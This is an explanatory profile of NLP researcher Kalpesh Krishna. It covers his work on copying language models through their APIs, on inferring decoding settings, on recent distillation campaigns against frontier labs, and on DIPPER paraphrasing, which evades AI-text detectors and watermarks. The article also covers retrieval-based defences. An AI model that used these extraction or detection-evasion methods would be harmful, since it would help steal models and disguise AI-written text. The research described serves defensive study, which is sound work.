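# Kalpesh Krishna: career and research on model security, paraphrasing and evaluation

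## From IIT Bombay to Google DeepMind

Kalpesh Krishna is a researcher in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. He finished a PhD at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2023 and then joined Google, where he works on the Gemini models. He is known mainly for three lines of work: showing in 2020 that an outsider can copy a model by querying it, studying in 2023 how rewording AI-written text defeats detectors, and developing several methods for checking whether long machine-written passages are accurate.

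A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then write, answer questions or classify text. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. Post-training comes after the first large training run and teaches the model to follow instructions and behave as intended. Companies often offer their models through an API, which lets outsiders send inputs and receive outputs without seeing the model itself.

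### Bombay, Chicago and Amherst

Most of the exact dates in Krishna's career come from Stackforce's *Kalpesh Krishna*, a profile on a recruiting site that reproduces first-person job descriptions. In the earliest entry, from November 2015 to August 2016, Krishna worked on open-source projects for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Part of this work was through Google Summer of Code, a programme that pays newcomers to write open-source software. Armen Zambrano mentored Krishna, who also did a project with James Graham.

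Krishna studied at IIT Bombay from 2014 to 2018 and earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering. In December 2016 he began research with Preethi Jyothi on neural language models and constraint-driven learning, which builds rules that people already know into what a model learns. His publication page lists an undergraduate thesis, *Constraint Driven Learning*, but no doctoral dissertation.

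Krishna spent the summer of 2017 working on speech recognition at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, under Karen Livescu, Kevin Gimpel and Liang Lu. The work led to two papers in 2018, the second through a remote collaboration with Livescu and Shubham Toshniwal. Both used connectionist temporal classification, a way to train a speech recognizer without first marking which slice of audio belongs to which letter. Krishna did not return to speech research, but co-authored a paper with Gimpel years later about explaining grammar errors.

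Krishna moved to Amherst in September 2018. His adviser, Mohit Iyyer, joined the university the same year, and Iyyer's curriculum vitae lists Krishna among four PhD students who started then (Iyyer, 2025). Krishna wrote a short paper on sentiment classification with Jyothi, from IIT Bombay, and Iyyer, from Amherst. Google later supported his doctorate with a PhD fellowship, which his biography on Underline, a site for conference talks, dates to 2021 (*Kalpesh Krishna*).

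Iyyer co-authored 19 of the 32 papers and reports on Krishna's publication page. John Wieting, a Google researcher, co-authored five, and Yixiao Song, Yapei Chang and Marzena Karpinska, all from Iyyer's group, co-authored three each. Iyyer, Wieting and Gimpel had worked together before Krishna's doctorate, publishing a paper in 2018 on generating paraphrases to fool language systems. Paraphrasing became one of Krishna's main subjects two years later.

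### The placements

Krishna spent part of every year from 2019 to 2022 at an industry or non-profit lab, and each placement corresponds to a paper.

| Dates | Host | Subject | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–December 2019 | Google AI Language: Gaurav Singh Tomar, Ankur Parikh | Copying models through their APIs | *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (2020) |
| May–November 2020 | Google Brain: Aurko Roy | Text generation | *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) |
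| June–September 2021 | Google: Partha Talukdar | Multilingual text generation | *Few-shot Controllable Style Transfer for Low-Resource Multilingual Settings* (2022) |
| October 2021–May 2022 | Google: John Wieting | Text generation | *RankGen* (2022) |
| June–August 2022 | Allen Institute for AI: Kyle Lo, Arman Cohan, Pradeep Dasigi | Human evaluation of long summaries | *LongEval* (2023) |

This section matches placements to papers by subject, date and co-authors. The match is strongest for 2019, where the job description and the paper share a topic and names. It is weaker for Wieting, who had already written a 2020 paper with Krishna and Iyyer on changing a text's style by paraphrasing it, and who later co-wrote the 2023 paraphrasing study. The first two internships also continued into the autumn at one day a week, so Krishna's work at Google and at Amherst was never clearly separate.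 Iyyer is on every paper in the table except the one with Talukdar.

Later work returns to the concerns of that paper and *RankGen*. The first paper is about style transfer, which means rewriting a sentence in a different style while roughly keeping its content. Krishna, Talukdar and their co-authors wanted to do this in languages that had no collections of text labelled by style, and found that existing methods often just copied the input. Their method instead learned from style differences between paraphrases. According to the abstract listed under *Kalpesh Krishna* in the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers in the field, it performed two to three times better than earlier work at changing formality and at mixing languages, across seven languages. A numerical setting controlled how strongly the model changed the style. The researchers also found that many of these languages had no means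 of measuring success, so they paid crowdworkers to judge formality in 4,000 sentence pairs in four Indic languages and used the results to design automatic evaluations.

*RankGen* addressed a different problem, that language models often assign high probability to repetitive or irrelevant continuations. Krishna, Chang, Wieting and Iyyer trained a separate model, with 1.2 billion parameters, to score how well a continuation fits the text before it. In training, the scorer learned to place the start of a passage close to its true continuation and away from both other passages in the same document and continuations written by a language model. A generator could then produce several candidates and keep the one with the highest score. English writers who compared the results preferred *RankGen*'s text 74.5% of the time over text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws each next word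 at random from the most probable ones. In 2023, Google gave Iyyer a $30,000 research award for a project that, judging by its title, extended the idea to computer code.

### Bard and Gemini

Krishna became a research scientist at Google in New York in September 2023, according to Stackforce. A biography written shortly after his doctorate, for his NLP with Friends seminar talk on *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, lists him on the team for Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. The job descriptions on Stackforce cover post-training and evaluation of the Gemini models, with a focus on instruction following, meaning whether a model does what the user asked in the form requested. From November 2024 they add steerability, or how easily users and developers can direct a model's behaviour, and cover the models behind Google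 Search as well as the Gemini app and the developer services.

According to a Stackforce profile, Krishna was promoted to senior research scientist in November 2024 and to staff research scientist in October 2025, and still held the second post in mid-2026. That profile is the only source for the two titles, but the employer is better documented. Iyyer's CV of February 2025 lists Krishna at Google Gemini, and *PLANTAIN* (Liang, Berant and colleagues, 2025) lists Krishna's affiliation as Google DeepMind in December 2025.

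Krishna's share of the credit for Gemini itself is harder to determine. The technical report on the first generation, the Gemini Team's *Gemini* (2023), has hundreds of contributors and lists Krishna among the "core contributors", who had "significant impact throughout the project". This role ranks below leads and above plain contributors. Contributions within each role count as equal and names appear in random order, so Krishna's position in the list doesn't indicate how much Krishna contributed. Krishna's publication page limits the credit to Bard and Gemini Advanced, the paid version of the chatbot, and refers readers to the report from its sixth section onward. This fits the timing, since someone who arrived in September 2023 is unlikely to have had much part in the first large training run of models that Google announced in December. The same page lists Krishna as a core contributor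 to the 2024 report on Gemini 1.5, without naming an area.

These credits show that Krishna worked on the models and that the team ranked the contribution above the lowest tier. The job descriptions indicate that the work was in post-training. Neither source connects Krishna to a particular method, decision or benchmark score, and Gemini's ability to follow instructions is not one person's result. Krishna's role is clearer in smaller papers. Krishna is first author on most of the doctoral work in the table above, and asterisks on the publication page mark Krishna as joint lead author with Sewon Min on *FActScore*, a 2023 measure of factual precision, and with Tu Vu on *FLAMe*, a 2024 family of models that grade other models' output. Vu and Krishna had started under Iyyer in the same year.

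Krishna has also co-written papers with several Gemini colleagues. Anhad Mohananey, Adam Stambler and Shyam Upadhyay, all core contributors to the first Gemini report, worked with Krishna on *FRAMES*, a test of systems that search for information before answering. Abhimanyu Goyal, another Gemini colleague, co-wrote *PLANTAIN* with Krishna.

### Plans before answers

*PLANTAIN* is the most detailed public account of Krishna's recent research on post-training. Anthony Liang, of Google DeepMind and the University of Southern California, is the lead author, and Krishna and Jacob Eisenstein are joint senior authors. Reasoning models write out a long hidden chain of thought before they reply, so if a model misreads a request, the user doesn't find out until the whole chain is finished. Liang and colleagues instead train models to alternate between hidden thinking and visible output, starting with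 a short plan that the user can accept or correct.

They worked with Qwen3, an openly available family of models, in sizes of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Instructions alone did not produce the behaviour, because the models tended to fold the plan back into the hidden reasoning. The authors therefore had a larger Qwen3 model write 125 examples of the new format and fine-tuned the smaller models on them. Reinforcement learning followed, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. For coding problems the reward was

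reward = format × (1 + correctness + helpfulness + unit test)

Format is 1 if the response has all its parts in the right order and 0 otherwise. Correctness is the share of tests that the code passes. Helpfulness is another language model's grade for the plan, from 0 to 1. The last term is 1 if the response includes its own block of tests. A response in the right format scores between 1 and 4, and one in the wrong format scores 0 even if its program is correct.

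Once a model reliably shows its plan first, a user can reject the plan before the compute-intensive part begins. The Rewind-and-Repeat method adds each rejected plan to a list of failures and has the model try again with that list in view. An automatic rater, a language model that scores or compares other models' output, stood in for the user. It saw the request and the plan but none of the hidden reasoning. About 22% of plans needed a second attempt, and the rater approved 61.5% of those at the first retry.

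The waiting time fell a good deal. Averaged over four benchmarks (mathematics, Python programming, database queries and reading comprehension), the 8-billion-parameter model produced 520 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, before its first visible output. The untrained model, thinking first and answering afterwards, produced 1,538. Accuracy is a more complicated story, because it depended on how many tokens each model could use:

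| Average % correct on first attempt | 4B, 4,096 tokens | 4B, 8,192 tokens | 8B, 4,096 tokens | 8B, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, then answer | 56.9 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Plan, then answer | 58.8 | 60.9 | 61.6 | 64.5 |
| Plan, with rewinds | 61.8 | 62.2 | 64.8 | 65.4 |

The improvement of about 6% that Liang and colleagues report in their abstract is for the larger model with rewinds under the tighter token limit. With twice the tokens, the gap shrinks from 5.8 points to 1.9, and the plan without rewinds gains only one point. Much of the advantage seems to come from the baseline running out of tokens, since the paper reports that many of its chains of thought had to be cut off. The gain is still useful where computing time is scarce, but it is narrower than a general improvement in reasoning.

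The evidence that the habit carries over to new kinds of task is also uneven. Liang and colleagues say the training used only coding tasks, but they list the mathematics benchmark among the training datasets. On the two benchmarks clearly outside the training set, reading comprehension scores rose by 5.8 points for the larger model under the tighter limit, before any rewinds, and database query scores did not change. Waiting time is measured only up to the first plan, even if the rater then rejects it. No human users took part, and Liang and colleagues name studies with people and with ambiguous requests as the next step.

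The paper's method also resembles *RankGen* in that both generate candidates and use a second model to choose among them. *RankGen* scores finished continuations, whereas the newer method chooses a short plan before most of the text is written. Nothing in the paper shows that Gemini uses the method.

### Talks

Two talks on this work have public abstracts. One, *Advances in Text Generation and the Perils of its Automatic Evaluation*, was a seminar at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute and drew on two papers that Krishna led. Only Krishna and Iyyer worked on both, and Iyyer's CV lists no talk there after the papers appeared, so Krishna was probably the speaker. According to the abstract, systems that beat all earlier ones on the standard automatic measures could lose on those same measures to trivial tricks such as copying the input.

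In the NLP with Friends talk, Krishna cites fake content and academic plagiarism as the reasons for detecting AI-written text. Krishna doesn't take a position on regulation or wider risks from AI in either abstract. The closest statement is a practical condition on the defence in the second talk, which requires a searchable record of everything a model has written. This record "must be maintained by a language model API provider".

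## Copying a language model through its public interface

Model extraction means building a working copy of a model by training on the answers it returns through its API. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, showed that an outsider could do this to the language systems of the time for a few hundred dollars, using queries that didn't have to make sense. The work began during Krishna's 2019 internship at Google, and the team presented it in 2020 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Most earlier research on extraction had dealt with image classifiers.

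### Why the victim's answers are enough

The title refers to BERT, a language model that Google released publicly in 2018. BERT processes text but doesn't generate it. Google trained it to predict hidden words in a large body of text, and it turns each word of an input into a list of numbers that reflects the whole surrounding passage. A developer who wanted a sentiment classifier would add a small layer on top and fine-tune the combined model on labelled examples. Because BERT was free, the labelled examples were the costly part and the one worth protecting.

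An outsider with API access sees only the input text and the output label, sometimes with a probability for each possible label. Fine-tuning requires only pairs of inputs and outputs, so an attacker can fine-tune the same public BERT on the API's outputs without seeing the victim's training data.

Krishna and colleagues queried the victim model with random strings of words and with real text from Wikipedia, making small adjustments for tasks that take two texts. The random strings worked because the victim and the copy both start from the public BERT, which already encodes most of the information about language that the copy needs. The queries only have to reveal how the victim uses that information to produce its answers.

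A test with QANet, a smaller question-answering model without BERT's pretraining, supports this explanation. Trained on real questions with the victim's answers, QANet scored 79.5 out of 100. Its score fell to 58.9 when the queries came from Wikipedia text and to 55.9 when they were random words. A copy that started from BERT lost only 4.5 points with the Wikipedia queries. XLNet, a stronger public model than BERT, made a better copy than BERT did, even though the victim was a BERT model. Releasing better models freely therefore also makes extraction easier.

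Part of the effect remains unexplained. The researchers chose nonsense questions that five separately trained victim models all answered the same way, and asked three people to answer them. The people's answers matched the models' less than a quarter of the time, compared with 77% for ordinary questions.

### How good the copies were

The researchers trained the victim models themselves, using four public datasets. In every row except the last, the attacker sent as many queries as the victim had training examples.

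| Task | Victim | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text | Queries | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2: is a sentence positive or negative? | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 | 67,349 | $62 |
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 392,702 | $388 |
| SQuAD: find the answer to a question in a paragraph | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 87,599 | $115 |
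| BoolQ: answer yes or no from a paragraph | 76.1 | training failed | 66.8 | 9,427 | $5 |
| BoolQ with 50 times the queries | 76.1 | – | 72.7 | 471,350 | $516 |

The SQuAD scores are F1 scores, which measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

On SQuAD, the victim model scored 90.6. A copy trained on 87,599 Wikipedia paragraphs, each paired with a meaningless question made from its words, scored 86.1, or 95% of the victim's score, for about $115. With a tenth as many queries, costing about $12, the copy scored 72.4. With ten times the original number, it scored 89.4, and a copy trained on random words scored 85.8. That many queries would cost about $1,150 at the same rates, so the closest copy would cost more than the "few hundred dollars" in the abstract. All these prices are rough because Google sold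 no question-answering API at the time, so the researchers used its rates for other text services.

The attack was weakest on BoolQ. Always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%, so the first copy had learned little. A copy with a high score could still behave differently from its victim, especially on inputs unlike those in the task. On ordinary SQuAD questions, the copy's answers closely matched the victim's (86.6 F1), but on new nonsense queries the match fell to 59.2 F1.

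Returning only a classifier's label and hiding its probabilities did little to prevent copying. The researchers tested this on three tasks, and the copied model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on each.

### Two defences and their limits

For membership classification, the researchers trained a separate classifier to tell genuine inputs from nonsense, so that the API could answer suspicious queries at random and the attacker would learn nothing from them. In tests with Wikipedia-based or random queries, the classifier labeled about 99% of fake and genuine queries correctly. For MNLI, accuracy dropped to 87.4% when the fake queries were real examples with the words shuffled.

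The classifier was trained on only one kind of nonsense, so an attacker could look for another kind that passes. It's also useless where genuine-looking queries are easy to collect, since blocking everything unusual would block paying customers too.

In API watermarking, a model's owner deliberately returns wrong answers to a tiny share of queries, here 0.1%, and records those queries and answers. A copy tends to memorize these errors, so the owner can later query a suspect model and look for them. Watermarking generated text is a different technique, which marks the wording itself. On MNLI, a copy trained in the usual way repeated 52.8% of the planted answers, while a copy of an unmarked model gave the same answers 2.8% of the time. On SQuAD, a copy trained in the usual way reproduced only 5.7% of the planted answers exactly. Making more than three times as many passes through the data raised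 this to 74.7%.

Watermarking can prove that a model was stolen, but it does not prevent the theft. It also works only if the thief makes the copy available for the owner to query, and a thief who expects a watermark can train the copy in ways that keep the watermark out.

In the blog post *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish*, Krishna and Papernot called defence "a tricky open problem" and wanted countermeasures that at least raise the attacker's costs while barely affecting legitimate users. They regarded their simple attacks as a lower bound on what a more sophisticated attacker could do.

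### The settings that turn probabilities into text

Unlike a BERT classifier, which returns a label, a model that writes text uses a decoding algorithm, which an outsider might also want to copy. For each next token, the model assigns a probability to every candidate, and the decoding algorithm chooses one. It may always choose the most likely token, or draw at random from a shortlist. A setting called temperature changes the odds by making each probability p proportional to p^(1/temperature). If one token is twice as likely as another, a temperature of 0.5 makes it four times as likely, which gives more predictable and less varied text.

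These settings are expensive to choose well because automatic scores are a poor guide to writing quality, so people have to read the results. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a company that compares nine configurations, generates 100 paragraphs with each and has 20 people judge every paragraph. At $3.50 per judgment, this costs $63,000. Ali Naseh and Amir Houmansadr of UMass Amherst wrote the paper with Krishna and Iyyer, and it won a Distinguished Paper Award at CCS, a computer security conference.

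Different settings produce different statistical patterns in a model's output, so the researchers could infer the settings from the output. In 100 simulated services built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, they identified the combination of algorithms every time. On the later GPT-3, they estimated a temperature of 0.8 as 0.795. Their estimates were rougher when a service limited the candidate words in two ways at once, and in one test they estimated a limit of 40 words as 35. The most demanding version of the attack would have cost between $0.80 and $40 at GPT-3's prices, depending on the model.

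The gap between $40 and $63,000 makes the danger look somewhat greater than it is, because settings tuned for one company's product are worth that much only to a rival with a similar model and task. Most of the method also needs the underlying model's probabilities, or a good approximation of them, and OpenAI's API supplied some of these at the time. The researchers attacked only systems they had set up themselves.

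Naseh and colleagues also proposed a defence that occasionally swaps a generated token for another likely one. This noise made a temperature of 0.8 look like 0.92, while making the text only slightly less predictable. But they tested the defence against the original attack, not against one adapted to it. Both defences in the 2020 paper had failed that harder test.

### From classifiers to frontier models

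In 2023 Naseh and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown a successful extraction attack on a model that generates open-ended text. American and Chinese companies are now in a dispute over such attacks, usually called distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Krishna and Papernot had distinguished the two terms. In their account, distillation usually starts with the original training data or something like it, uses the larger model's confidence scores and aims to make a smaller model. An extractor has neither the data nor the scores and aims to match the victim model's performance. By that distinction, what AI companies now call distillation attacks are closer to extraction.

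In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google disclosed attempts on their own models the same month, according to Just Security. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had named seven Chinese labs and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, more than 1,700 times the number of queries in the SQuAD example.

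The basic idea hasn't changed since 2020. The copier sees only outputs, starts from an already capable model and pays for answers instead of producing its own training data. But the answers are now much richer. Copying a BERT classifier could yield one narrow skill, while the recent campaigns targeted reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. Anthropic also reported that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers to provide the reward signal for another model's reinforcement learning.

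The queries are no longer recognizable individually, either. Anthropic describes prompts that seem harmless until tens of thousands of variations arrive from coordinated accounts. Krishna and colleagues had said membership classification would not work in this situation, so detection has moved from single queries to patterns across accounts. Even that fails if a lab doesn't send the queries itself. Anthropic (2026) reported that SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct querying.

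Some of the official advice still resembles the 2020 defences. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI recommend detecting suspicious traffic, subtly altering the responses to it and sharing intelligence between companies. The first two measures together are close to membership classification with its random answers. The agencies also report that the Chinese companies check the quality of the responses to spot such countermeasures, which makes them the kind of adaptive attackers that the 2020 paper warned about.

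Anthropic now has Claude summarize its reasoning instead of showing it in full. Hiding probabilities did little to protect a BERT classifier from copying, but that is weak evidence against hiding reasoning, because an attacker can learn far more from a full chain of thought than from a few probabilities. Some evidence suggests that defences can at least redirect an attacker. Anthropic says that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model, whose safeguards Zhipu judged weaker.

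Most of the public evidence comes from the companies making the accusations. Anthropic competes with the labs it names, supports export controls against China and holds the account records behind its figures. Anthropic says its research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, which shows what distillation can do but not how much any named model gained from Claude.

The agencies go further, inferring from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Their list of copied models includes Gemini, on which Krishna now works. They also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until that September.

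Evidence from outside the American labs and government supports the general claim, though not every detail. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

Anthropic calls distillation legitimate when a lab applies it to its own models, but objects to the fraudulent accounts and the breach of its terms. In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that asked policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorized data collection. Caixin Global (2026) reports on the letter and quotes a Chinese compliance specialist who says neither Chinese nor US law has a clear, usable definition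 of distillation. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of October, the US government had put no Chinese lab on its trade blacklist over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on it.

The companies' own blocks may be having more effect. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) links them to delays in major Chinese releases, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. But new American limits on overseas computing power arrived in the same month, so it is unclear how much of the delay the blocks caused.

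## Paraphrasing and the detection of AI-written text

Krishna's work on AI-text detection grew out of his research on writing style. In 2020 Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer treated style transfer as a paraphrasing problem. A paraphraser is a model that rewords a text while keeping roughly the same meaning. Theirs turned stylized sentences, such as lines from Shakespeare, into plain ones. A second model learned to turn the plain versions back into the originals, and could then rewrite other plain sentences in Shakespeare's style. The method worked because paraphrasing removes much of a text's distinctive wording. AI-text detectors, which judge whether a language model wrote a text, often rely on distinctive wording.

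The later work used material from two 2022 projects. PAR3, which Krishna built with Katherine Thai and others, matches English translations of the same foreign novels paragraph by paragraph. Each matched pair is a paraphrase because the two translators put the same content in different words. *RankGen*, the model that ranks continuations, came with a training set of more than 70 million machine-written passages, some of which were later used as a test database.

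### A paraphraser for whole paragraphs

In 2023 Krishna, Yixiao Song, Marzena Karpinska, Wieting and Iyyer built DIPPER, a paraphraser with 11 billion parameters, to test how well detectors identify AI-written text after it has been reworded. They presented it at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. DIPPER rewrites several sentences together and can use the surrounding text, including the user's original request, as context. Most paraphrasers of the time rewrote one sentence at a time without context.

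The training data came from PAR3. The team matched the sentences of two translations of a paragraph, took a run of sentences from one translation and shuffled the matching sentences from the other. They fine-tuned T5-XXL, a Google language model, to reproduce the first passage from the shuffled one. Each of the 6.3 million examples included two numbers, which measured how much the wording and the order differed. Users can set these numbers to control how heavily the finished model rewrites.

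### What the detectors look for

The study tested three groups of detectors, one of which looks for watermarks. A text watermark is a statistical pattern added to a model's output to make it recognizable later. In the scheme the team tested, the previous word determines a random division of the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the model slightly favours green ones. The detector flags text that has more green words than chance would explain.

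Statistical methods need no cooperation from the model's owner. DetectGPT makes small changes to a text and checks whether a language model assigns the original a much higher probability than the altered versions, which tends to be true of machine-written text. Classifiers learn from labelled examples of human-written and machine-written text. OpenAI offered one in 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

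Each of these methods gives a text a score and labels it AI-written if the score passes a chosen threshold. Krishna's team set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly labeled 1% of human-written texts as AI-written, a false positive rate they considered probably still too high for real use. They then measured how much AI-written text each detector caught. The table shows the results for continuations of Wikipedia passages, before and after DIPPER's heaviest rewriting.

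| % of AI texts caught | GPT2-XL, original | GPT2-XL, reworded | OPT-13B, original | OPT-13B, reworded | GPT-3.5, original | GPT-3.5, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100.0 | 57.2 | 99.9 | 52.8 | – | – |
| DetectGPT | 70.3 | 4.6 | 14.3 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6 | 14.8 | 11.3 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 15.6 |
| GPTZero, a commercial tool | 13.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 1.8 |

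Apart from the watermark, most of these detectors were already failing on unparaphrased text. The team's statement that paraphrasing significantly lowered accuracy for all models, detectors and tasks is also too strong. Of GPT-3.5's long answers to questions, OpenAI's classifier caught 40.5% in their original form, 43.1% after lighter rewording and 38.1% after the heaviest rewording.

The attack matters only if the reworded text keeps its meaning. Three English teachers or editors compared 60 paraphrases with their originals, and 81% of their ratings were "nearly equivalent" or "approximately equivalent". That share fell from 95% for the lightest rewording to 70% for the heaviest. None of the 60 paraphrases had reordered sentences, whereas the lowest detection rates in the table come from text that DIPPER had also reordered. When DIPPER reworded text just as heavily but didn't reorder it,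 DetectGPT caught 8.7% of the GPT2-XL texts and the watermark detector caught 68.9%. The raters' comments showed that DIPPER sometimes dropped content or changed unusual names.

### What a 1% error rate means

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays by students and 100 by a language model, and the detectors perform as they did on GPT2-XL's text. At a false positive rate of 1%, each detector would wrongly flag 10 of the students' essays.

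| Detector | AI essays caught | Honest essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT, original text | 70 | 10 | 13% |
| DetectGPT, all AI essays reworded | 5 | 10 | 67% |
| Watermark, original text | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| Watermark, all AI essays reworded | 57 | 10 | 15% |

Once AI-written essays have been reworded, a student whom DetectGPT flags is twice as likely to be innocent as guilty. Krishna and the other authors concluded that detectors were "not useful in their current state". That was fair to DetectGPT and GPTZero at the time, but too harsh on the watermark, which still detected more than half of the reworded texts and which the authors called the most resilient method. However, a university couldn't use the watermark to clear a student, since its absence might only mean that someone had reworded the essay.

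### Searching the provider's own records

The team's proposed defence was retrieval, which means searching a stored collection of texts for those that best match a query. The company that runs the model stores everything the model writes and converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a teacher submits an essay, the company converts it in the same way and compares it with every stored text:

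score = the highest value, over all stored texts i, of (y′ · yᵢ) / (|y′| × |yᵢ|)

Here y′ is the vector for the essay and yᵢ the vector for a stored text. The fraction measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, and an exact copy scores 1. The company flags the essay if the score exceeds a threshold, T. Lowering T catches more of the heavily reworded text, but also flags more human writing that resembles a stored text.

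The team also tried BM25, an older search method that matches words and gives rare ones more weight. BM25 caught 95.2% of the most heavily reworded GPT2-XL answers in a pool of 9,000 texts from three models, compared with 75.4% for vectors that represent meaning. Matching words therefore worked better, even though the argument for retrieval was that paraphrasing leaves meaning intact. A paraphraser that kept fewer of the original words might weaken the defence more than DIPPER did.

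The larger tests used *RankGen*'s training data. In two databases of 15 million texts each, retrieval detected 97.3% of reworded passages in the style of Project Gutenberg books and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia, again at a 1% false positive rate. It did badly on short texts, detecting less than a quarter when given only the first 20 words, and results levelled off at around 50 words.

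It is less certain that this would work for a popular chatbot. The team estimated that ChatGPT had about 2 billion visits a month, so their largest database corresponds to less than 1% of one month's use. Storage would not be an obstacle, since they estimated it at about 5 terabytes a month, but accuracy might be. As the database grew from 1 million to 15 million texts, detection fell by one percentage point for the books but by almost ten for Wikipedia. In their list of limitations, the team call the loss small and cite only the figure for the books. They suggest narrowing the search by date, for example to the weeks when students were working on an assignment. They also note that only a provider could run a test with billions of texts.

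### The objections and the replies

Privacy is the most serious objection, because the service would give outsiders indirect access to everything the model has written for its users. The authors propose limiting access to trusted users such as teachers, returning only a yes or no answer, restricting the number of queries and removing personal details. These measures would reduce what an outsider could learn, but the provider would still hold a permanent record of its users' conversations.

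Such a record may conflict with the right to erasure under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, since a student could ask the provider to delete the evidence. Krishna and colleagues argue that detection justifies temporarily overriding deletion requests. They cite the law's exceptions for freedom of expression and for legal claims, and OpenAI's practice of keeping deleted chats for 30 days to check for abuse. The comparison with OpenAI is weak because 30 days is too short for many disputes over essays. The exception for legal claims also fits one particular dispute more easily than the storage of every user's output in case a dispute arises.

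Each provider can also search only its own records, so a teacher would have to ask every company. The authors acknowledge this but offer no remedy. Their test with the pooled output of three models suggests that a shared database could work technically, but it would make the privacy problem worse.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, leave no central record of their output. Krishna and his co-authors reply that most major providers kept their models behind APIs, and that watermarking has the same gap because users of a downloaded model can leave the watermark out. Both points were fair in 2023, but the first has weakened as open-weight models have improved. The second also limits their advice to combine retrieval with watermarking. Combining them makes sense for a single provider's output, since a stored copy can still match after paraphrasing has removed the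 watermark, but neither method covers a model that runs on someone's own computer.

A retrieval detector is harder to copy than a classifier because a copy would need the provider's database. Krishna's earlier work showed that outsiders can copy a classifier by querying it, and an attacker with a copy can test reworded drafts in private. Without a copy of the retrieval detector, an attacker has to test drafts through the provider, which can limit queries and watch for people who keep submitting slightly altered versions of one text.

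### Is reliable detection possible at all?

At about the same time, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argued that detection has a mathematical ceiling. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random AI-written text a higher score than a random human-written one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The ceiling depends on the total variation distance, TV, which is 0 if people and the model produce the same texts with the same frequencies and 1 if their writing never overlaps:

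AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.1, the best possible detector scores 0.595, barely better than guessing. As models write more like people, TV shrinks and this maximum falls towards 0.5.

Krishna and colleagues replied that their defence "directly contradicts" this result, because a database search works equally well however human the text sounds. They are right about the search, but it gets around the impossibility result without disproving it. The ceiling applies to someone who has only the text and general knowledge of how people and models write. A provider also knows which texts its model has produced, and a person is very unlikely to write one of them by chance. With that knowledge, the two sources hardly overlap, so TV is close to 1 and the formula allows near-perfect detection.

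Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) objected on different grounds in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They showed that small differences between human and AI text add up over longer texts or several samples, so detection is nearly always possible with enough writing from the same source. This helps with an account that posts hundreds of reviews, but much less with a single short essay.

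The two sides also disagree about repeated paraphrasing. Sadasivan and colleagues reported that several rounds also defeat retrieval while degrading the text only slightly, and that the reworded passages remained just as useful for answering questions. Krishna's team had excluded this attack because they expected it to change the meaning too much. Whether the attack is practical depends on how much change in meaning an attacker will accept, and a student handing in an essay may accept more than a researcher would.

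The University of Maryland's *Researchers Develop and Test AI Text-Detector Tools* gives the views of three of the university's researchers on detection. Soheil Feizi, a co-author of the impossibility result, says nobody can ever reliably tell whether a person or an AI wrote a sentence. Furong Huang, who worked on the reply with Chakraborty, thinks more data would improve detectors but expects "a constant arms race". Tom Goldstein, who helped design the watermark that DIPPER weakened, prefers watermarks because they very rarely lead to false accusations, though he says companies need to agree on a standard for them.

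### A watermark that outsiders can add

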